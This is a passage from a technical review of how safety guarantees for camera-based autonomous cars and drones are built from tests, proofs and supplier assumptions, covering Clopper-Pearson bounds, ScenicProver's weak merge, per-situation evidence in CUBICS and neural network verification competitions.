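1. It starts with a radius large enough to be safe, for example 2 m, and plans the car's movements.
2. The car repeats the plan many times while the engineers record how far pedestrians stray from the predicted path. This gives a radius that is valid for the current plan, say 1.2 m.
3. The method calculates how far a new plan could change the pedestrian's path, say 0.3 m, and adds this to the radius.
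4. It plans again with a radius of 1.5 m and repeats the process.

Each plan is safe with the chosen probability, as long as the limit on the pedestrian's reaction is correct. That limit depends on how strongly a person reacts to the car's movements, and nobody can prove a value for it. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) likewise adds an offset for each change of controller. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) instead looks for a safety margin at which the distribution stops shifting.

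The most direct remedy is to test the finished system with its final controller. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) samples starting states from the conditions of use, runs the final controller from each and counts the failures. The count covers every effect of the loop, but engineers have to repeat the test for each new controller, which contracts were meant to avoid.

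A controller can also make the network's task easier. *VISION-SLS* (2026) describes a method that plans the route and the controller together and steers towards states where perception errors are small. On a simulated racing car with a laser scanner, this method was safe in 100 percent of runs, compared with 93 percent reported for an earlier method. The *VISION-SLS* guarantee depends on a valid bound for the perception error in each state.

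### Errors over a whole drive

Even if the controller never leaves the tested range, failures add up over time. At 20 images per second, a 30-second drive has 600 frames. Suppose the network returns a bad estimate in 0.1 percent of frames. The union bound adds the failure rates of all the frames, so the probability of at least one bad estimate is at most 600 × 0.001 = 60 percent. If failures are independent, the probability is 1 − 0.999^600, or about 45 percent.

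The probability could also be as low as 0.1 percent, if every estimate is bad on one drive in a thousand and none is bad on the others. That case has the fewest drives with an error but may be the most dangerous, because the controller never receives a usable estimate on those drives.

For the union bound over a 30-second drive to be 1 percent, the network could fail on at most one frame in 60,000. Showing this at 95 percent confidence would take about 180,000 independent images without a failure. Even then, the failure rate might not stay constant in a closed loop, because one bad estimate can bring the car closer than in any test image, and the network makes more errors at that distance.

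### Contracts that tolerate bad frames

A single bad frame rarely causes a crash, so the contract does not have to forbid every bad frame. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), simulated cars followed another vehicle that their perception sometimes missed. The share of drives without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75 percent and then levelled off. Even at low detection rates, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps between detections were short enough.

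The contract can therefore limit how bad frames cluster. Research on computer tasks that sometimes miss their deadlines uses the (m, K) constraint, which allows at most m failures in any K consecutive executions. *SAW* (2020), a verification tool, checks whether a system stays safe indefinitely under such a constraint. Each run either satisfies the constraint or does not, so the exact theory applies, and refinement and composition work as usual.

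For the braking car, suppose at most one of any three consecutive estimates is off by more than 2 m. The controller can use the median of the last three, which always falls within the range of the good estimates. The oldest estimate is two frames, or 0.1 seconds, old. If the gap changes at no more than 10 m/s, it has changed by at most 1 m since then, so the median is within 2 + 1 = 3 m of the true gap, as the controller's contract assumes. If the gap can change at 20 m/s, the error could reach 4 m, so the network's contract is no longer sufficient.

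If frames fail independently at a rate of 0.1 percent, a 600-frame drive has a 45 percent chance of containing at least one bad frame, but only about a 0.12 percent chance of breaking this constraint. If half of all bad frames are followed by another, the chance of breaking the constraint rises to about 14 percent. Engineers therefore have to measure how failures cluster, which they cannot learn from a test set of unrelated images.

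*The missing link* (2021) makes this connection part of the safety argument for a perception component. In its example of a car turning left across traffic, repeated errors in locating an oncoming vehicle can produce a wrong estimate of its speed, causing the car to turn when it should wait. The argument uses the probabilities of patterns in single frames to bound the probability of such a sequence of errors. The formula linking these probabilities can differ between conditions because rain, for example, may disturb many frames in a row.

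Longer failures require a fallback. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) defines a perception fault as an error outside a fixed bound, and plans a fallback alongside the normal course of action. The fallback uses only a measurement that does not depend on the faulty perception. *Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels* (2020) computes the states from which a system can stay safe after losing all observations. Both methods need a way to detect the failure, and the second guarantees safety only if detection is instantaneous.

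How long a failure may go unnoticed depends on the gap. Suppose the car is closing at 10 m/s, the car ahead keeps its speed, and the brakes can slow the car at 8 m/s². Braking to match the other car's speed uses up 10²/(2 × 8) = 6.25 m of the gap. At a gap of 40 m, the car can continue for about 3.4 seconds, or 67 frames, before it has to brake. At 12 m, it has just under 0.6 seconds, or 11 frames. A controller that follows at 12 m therefore needs a network whose failures are much shorter, and the engineers have no test images at that distance.

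## Combining tests, proofs and supplier promises

A rate in a contract needs evidence. For the braking car, this usually comes from tests for the network, a proof for the controller and the supplier's data sheet for the brakes. To use all three in one calculation, engineers express each as a lower limit on the success rate, with a confidence that the limit is correct.

### From a test campaign to a guarantee

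Suppose engineers draw n drives at random and independently from the test distribution, and the network keeps its contract on k of them. The true success rate may be lower than k/n, because the engineers may have been lucky. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, a method from 1934, limits how much lower it can be:

1. The engineers choose a confidence c, such as 0.999.
2. For any success rate p, the binomial distribution gives the probability of at least k successes in n drives.
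3. The bound is the rate p at which this probability equals 1 − c.

If the true success rate were below the bound, the probability of seeing at least this many successes would be less than 1 − c. The bound is therefore too high in at most a fraction 1 − c of test campaigns.

If there are no failures, then k = n, so the probability in step 2 is p^n and the bound is (1 − c)^(1/n). Showing 99.9 percent success at 99.9 percent confidence takes 6,905 drives without a failure, because 0.999^n first drops below 0.001 at n = 6,905. With one failure, it takes about 9,230 drives.

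*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) reviews the statistics in tools that estimate probabilities from simulations. Many of these tools return wrong results more often than they state. A common cause is the textbook interval based on the normal distribution, whose width is proportional to √(k/n × (1 − k/n)) for k successes in n drives. After ten good drives and no bad ones, the width is zero, so the method gives a success rate of exactly 100 percent. Another common method, the Okamoto bound, is correct but needs far more data: about 3.45 million failure-free drives for the result that Clopper-Pearson reaches with 6,905. The paper recommends Clopper-Pearson.

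The bound is valid only if the engineers fix the number of drives in advance. Showing 99 percent success at 95 percent confidence takes 299 failure-free drives. If the supplier restarts the count after every failure, a network that fails on 2 percent of drives will pass after about 21,000 drives on average, and any network that sometimes succeeds will eventually pass.

The drives must also be independent. At 20 images per second, 6,905 images are less than six minutes of video. They show one road in one kind of light, so for a contract about whole drives they count as a single test.

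### Three kinds of evidence

*ScenicProver* builds on Scenic, a programming language for describing random traffic scenes. A Scenic program defines the distribution of starting scenes, and a simulator continues each scene into a run. A run satisfies a contract if "if A, then G" is true of it. Evidence for a contract is any procedure that returns a lower limit on the share of runs that satisfy it, correct with confidence at least c. Engineers can supply three kinds:

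- **Tests.** The tool simulates a fixed number of runs, counts those that satisfy the contract and calculates the Clopper-Pearson bound.
- **Proofs.** The engineer proves that every possible run satisfies the contract, in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step. A valid proof gives a limit of 100 percent, and an invalid one gives 0.
- **Assumptions.** The engineer enters a rate and a confidence, for example from a supplier's data sheet. The tool calculates with them as if a correct procedure had produced them.

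Refinement then preserves the limits, and composition combines limits p1 and p2 into p1 + p2 − 1. The combined confidence is c1 × c2 if the pieces of evidence are independent, and at least c1 + c2 − 1 otherwise. For two confidences of 99.9 percent, these values differ by one in a million.

If no run fails, raising confidence from 99.9 to 99.99 percent takes a third more runs, whereas showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. A designer with 20 tested parts can therefore raise the confidence of each test to 99.99 percent and still have 99.8 percent confidence for the whole system.

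### Weak merge

Testing is expensive, and it is wasted where a proof already covers the situation. The weak merge in *ScenicProver* helps here, because it can combine a proved contract for some situations with a tested contract for the rest:

C1 ⋈ C2 = (A1 ∪ A2, G1 ∪ G2 ∪ ¬(A1 ∪ A2)).

The weak merge requires only one of the two guarantees to hold, so it can discard information. If a network has an error bound of 2 m in clear weather and 6 m in fog, the weak merge guarantees only a 6 m bound in either condition. It loses no information if both contracts have the same guarantee.

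When C1 has a proof, the tool proceeds as follows:

1. Lean checks the proof of C1.
2. The tool draws n scenes from the distribution.
3. It counts every scene in which A1 holds as a success, without simulating it.
4. It simulates the other scenes and counts the runs that satisfy C2.
5. It calculates the Clopper-Pearson bound from the total count.

The tool saves time only if it can determine from the first scene whether the proof applies. It can do this when the proof depends on the weather or the width of the car ahead, but not when it depends on an event in the middle of a drive.

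If the proof covers a share s of the situations, m simulated runs in the remaining situations are equivalent to m/(1 − s) runs across all situations. If no run fails, the highest failure rate that the engineers cannot rule out is multiplied by 1 − s. A proof that covers half of the situations halves this rate, and one that covers 90 percent reduces it to a tenth.

### A braking car and a drone

In the first study, a car has to stay more than 5 m behind another. Radar, laser and camera each measure the distance, and the car uses the median. The perception contract requires this median to be within 0.1 m of the true distance throughout the drive. The developers assumed the suppliers' guarantees that the radar is accurate to 0.1 m if the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide, and that the laser is equally accurate without rain or snow. If both conditions hold, two of the three values are within 0.1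 m, so the median is too. A proof based on this argument covered 35 percent of the situations. The developers also proved in Lean that the controller commands full braking when the measured distance is too short, and assumed that the brakes work as specified in at least 99 percent of runs.

In the second study, a drone flies along a wall in wind. It must never come within 1 m of the wall or the floor, but must approach them when far away. It estimates its position from satellite signals and from a camera combined with motion sensors. The developers assumed both methods are accurate to 0.3 m under their rated conditions, such as good satellite reception and a horizontal wind of at most 6 m/s. With a further assumption about how the drone responds to commands, they proved the contract for 53 percent of the situations.

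The table gives the results after eight hours of simulation, leaving out scenes that the tool rejected.

| Campaign | Simulated runs | Counted without simulation | Failures | Limit for the tested contract | Limit for the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking, tested everywhere | 3,594 | 0 | 220 | 92.55% | 91.55% |
| Braking, with weak merge | 3,643 | 1,876 | 197 | 95.59% | 94.59% |
| Drone, tested everywhere | 1,752 | 0 | 0 | 99.61% | 99.61% |
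| Drone, with weak merge | 1,738 | 1,980 | 0 | 99.81% | 99.81% |

Both drone campaigns simulated almost the same number of flights, and none failed. The failure rate that the developers could not rule out fell from 0.39 to 0.19 percent entirely because of the 1,980 sampled flights that the proof covered.

The braking comparison is less clear. The developers describe the 91.55 percent as the result of testing the whole system, but it combines a test of perception alone with the assumed 99 percent for the brakes. A real whole-system test would count a drive as a failure only if the gap fell to 5 m or less. Many distance errors of more than 0.1 m would not bring the gap that low, so such a test could well have given a higher limit than either figure in the table.

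The failure counts are also inconsistent. Perception failed on 6.1 percent of drives when tested everywhere, and on 5.4 percent outside the proved region. If it never failed inside the region, as the proof implies, the overall rate should have been about 0.65 × 5.4 = 3.5 percent. A rate of 6.1 percent requires failures on about 7 percent of the drives inside the region, and the samples are too large for chance to explain this. The simulated radar and laser may sometimes violate the supplier guarantees that the proof assumes, or the two campaigns may have differed in some other way. If the guarantees are violated, the 95.59 percent limit is wrong for the simulated car, which kept the contract on only 93.9 percent of drives in the campaign that tested everywhere. That campaign should have included over 1,200 drives inside the proved region, so the developers could check whether any of its failures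 occurred there.

Neither study contains a trained network. The braking study models the camera as the true distance plus a small amount of random noise, and the drone study models its two position estimates as the true position plus errors. The studies therefore demonstrate the calculation but contain no evidence about perception from images. The conditions are also narrow. The car's contract assumes that both cars drive at no more than 5.4 m/s (about 19 km/h), and a faster drive would count as a success under the "if A, then G" reading.

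The developers state that the limits hold only for the simulated system, and leave the gap between simulation and the real world to future work. If no event is more than d more probable in the real world than in the simulator, the real success rate is at least the simulated limit minus d. With d at 2 percentage points, the drone's limit falls from 99.81 to 97.81 percent, a loss ten times as large as the gain from the proofs. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) treats this gap as a separate problem. Its method builds a simplified model of perception from sample runs, derives a safety guarantee from the model, and checks offline whether the guarantee is valid in the setting where the system will operate.

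In the braking study, the developers wrote the proofs by hand, which took significant time. In the drone study, the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote them in a few minutes. The AI-written proofs are no less reliable, because the tool generates each theorem from the contracts and Lean checks the proof. An engineer still has to check that the contracts describe the right requirement and that the assumptions are true.

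### Retesting only the part that changed

*ScenicProver* suggests retesting only the components that changed. This is sound only if the unchanged components have proofs, because a limit established by testing holds only for the distribution of runs tested, and a new network changes that distribution.

An assumed figure has the same weakness even before anything changes, because a brake supplier's rate comes from the supplier's own tests.

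Recorded camera images can sometimes replace new drives, even though the network's estimates affect how the car moves. Engineers run the new network on the images, pass its estimates to the controller and compare the resulting brake commands with the recorded ones. If all commands on a drive match, the car would have moved the same way with the new network, so the recording is valid for that network too. If the commands differ on a share δ of drives, the success rate of the brakes can have dropped by at most δ. For example, if the commands match on all of 1,000 independent drives, δ is at most 0.3 percent at 95 percent confidence, and a success rate of 99 percent could have fallen to 98.7 percent at worst. But the method is useless for a network that makes the car brake one frame earlier, because this changes the commands on nearly every drive with braking.

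*Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well testing a new module alone predicts its effect on the whole system. In the paper's simulated robot tasks, separate networks control reaching, grasping, lifting and placing. In a task where two arms put a peg into a hole, one version of a module succeeded in 88 percent of tests on its own, and the other versions in at most 32 percent. Including that version changed the success rate of the whole chain of modules by up to 52 percentage points. In a door task, however, a much better module for the final phase did not improve the chain.

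They then compared ways of deciding whether to accept an update, using 48 updates to the two-arm task. Testing the module alone matched the reference verdict in 75 percent of cases, as did retesting the entire chain. The full retest probably did no better in part because it tolerated a drop of 5 percentage points, while the reference verdict tolerated none. The best method tested modules alone when the difference between versions was large and the whole chain when it was small. It was right in 81.25 percent of cases and took half as much testing as retesting everything. These figures suggest that separate tests are a useful filter, but an error rate of nearly one in five is far too high for a guarantee.

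Old evidence may also be partly reusable when the surroundings change but the system does not. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider an automated car that has driven safely in winter and must now drive in summer. An assessor states a few beliefs, for example 80 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 in each season, and 90 percent confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The method then calculates the lowest resulting confidence that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, across all probability distributions that agree with these beliefs.

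With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter data, that confidence is 84.4 percent. A further 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raise it to 89.9 percent, about the same gain as 120 more summer scenarios. More winter data adds little, because the assessor's 90 percent belief limits its contribution. The paper leaves changes to the system itself, such as a retrained network, to future work. Zheng and colleagues likewise list rules for updating evidence after deployment as something researchers still have to develop.

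### One contract per situation, updated from the field

An overall success rate becomes invalid when the weather mix changes, which stating a rate for each condition avoids. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, update such rates with data from operation. They divide the operating conditions into situations, such as "rain at night", and give the network a separate guarantee for each. Evidence can come from shadow mode, in which the network runs in the car without influencing it.

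Each guarantee consists of three numbers that add up to 1. After r successes and s failures, they are

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

The estimated success rate is the belief plus half the uncertainty. With no data, the uncertainty is 1 and the estimate is 0.5. If the car cannot determine which situation it is in, the method splits the evidence between the possible situations by probability. For example, if the probability of rain is 80 percent, one missed pedestrian adds 0.8 failures to the rain count and 0.2 to the dry count.

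The main experiment ran YOLOv12, an object detector, on the 10,000 validation images of BDD100K, a public driving dataset. The success rate is the share of people in the images that the detector found. The last column adds the Clopper-Pearson limit at 95 percent confidence, calculated from the published counts.

| Situation | People | Found | Estimated rate | Uncertainty | 95% lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
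| All images | 24,650 | 16,101 | 0.653 | 0.0001 | 0.65 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 0.650 | 0.0005 | 0.64 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 0.581 | 0.0053 | 0.54 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 0.250 | 0.0833 | 0.09 |

The detector found 65 percent of people overall, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. An engineer can exclude these conditions from the contract or collect more images of them. When Herd and colleagues combined the rates for each situation into one, weighted by how often each situation occurs, they again got 65.3 percent, but with about 21 times the uncertainty. The extra uncertainty comes from rare situations with little data and from not knowing exactly how often each situation occurs.

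Even so, the estimate makes a poor guarantee when data are scarce. The set contained one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it, yet the estimated success rate for this situation is 0.33. A contract should contain a lower limit instead, which is 0 for the truck. The limits in the table may also be too high, because several people can appear in one image, and a dark or blurred image affects all of them.

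Labelling errors can do more harm. Herd and colleagues moved some of the clear-day evidence into other situations to simulate a car that misjudges the weather, and concluded that this mainly makes the guarantees less specific, without creating false certainty. But under their formulas, moving 5 percent of the clear-day evidence into fog at dawn or dusk raises the estimated rate for that situation from 0.25 to 0.61 and lowers its uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.008. The contract would then appear to have ample evidence for a rate that the detector never reached in fog.

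The method also never discounts old data, so counts from before a retraining would still support the new network unless engineers reset them. It has so far covered only one component. Herd and colleagues suggest that a perception network's guarantee could serve as evidence for the planner's assumption, but leave such combinations to future work. The driving images came with labels, but in the field, a person or another system has to establish that the detector missed someone before the method can count the miss.

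### What proofs about networks add

A proof about the perception network itself could increase the share of situations that need no tests. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual competition between tools for such proofs. Each task consists of a network, a range for every input, a requirement on the output and a time limit. The tool has to prove that the output meets the requirement for all inputs in these ranges, or find an input for which it doesn't.

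Most of the tools calculate bounds layer by layer. If a neuron computes x − y, with x between 0.9 and 1.1 and y between 0.4 and 0.6, its output lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Repeating this for every neuron gives a range for the network's estimate. The range is often too wide, because the calculation doesn't account for x and y depending on the same pixel. If both were copies of one pixel with a value between 0.9 and 1.1, x − y would always be 0, but the calculation would give a range of −0.2 to 0.2. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, narrows the range by tracking linear relations between neurons. Where the bounds are still too wide, it splits the problem into smaller cases and calculates bounds for each.

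The largest network in the 2025 competition has 138 million parameters and classifies photographs. Its tasks range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. The two vision transformers, a newer type of network, have fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Their tasks allow each colour value to change by at most 1/255 of its range.

Almost no other camera image falls inside such a range. In a weak merge, the share s of proved situations would therefore be close to 0, and engineers would have to run as many tests as before.

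One benchmark comes much closer to the braking car. It joins two networks. The first takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and generates a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. The second estimates the distance from the image. The tool has to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance for all inputs in a small range. The joined network has five inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and one of them is the true gap, so the proved statement has the form of a perception contract. The proof covers only the generator's images, which measure 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. Tests are still needed to check whether real images of a car 38 m ahead resemble them.

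Local proofs can also help while a system is operating. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues applied this idea to the taxiing aircraft. They replaced the camera and network with error rates measured on a set of images, calculated the safety of the complete system, and used local analyses of the network as run-time guards. These guards only have to cover the images that the camera takes, not all images in advance.

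A proof may also be about the wrong network. Engineers usually train a network in one program and export it to another, and an export error can change, for example, how the network treats the edges of an image. *TorchLean* (2026) points out that a certificate for the wrong version does not cover the intended computation. TorchLean defines networks inside Lean and checks certificates from outside tools against the same definition. Without such a check, *ScenicProver* would have to treat an outside tool's result as an assumption. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one. One entrant's "proofs" are only high-confidence results from sampling.

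### Testing a contract instead of a property

Incer and colleagues end their 2023 paper on the algebra of contracts with the open question of whether engineers can soundly extend testing from properties, where it is well developed, to contracts. A property is a set of runs, so one run outside the set refutes it, and a random sample of runs gives an estimate of how often it is violated. Only the refutation carries over to contracts, where one run in which the assumption holds and the guarantee fails proves that the component doesn't implement its contract.

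Passed tests are harder to interpret because the guarantee must hold in every environment that satisfies the assumption, and engineers can test only in the environments they have built. *ScenicProver* avoids this difficulty by fixing one distribution of runs. The contract then becomes the property "if A, then G", and the rate at which it holds in tests is valid for that distribution. However, two teams can no longer test in different environments and use the composition rule to combine their results, which was the reason for giving the parts separate contracts.

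Testing the contract itself would require searching for the hardest environment that the assumption permits. Damera and colleagues did this for their warehouse robot by simulating neighbours that behaved at the limits of their contracts. Such a search can find an environment in which the component fails, but it cannot show that none exists. The contract theory has no rule for how many environments a component must pass in before its result can be used in the composition formula.
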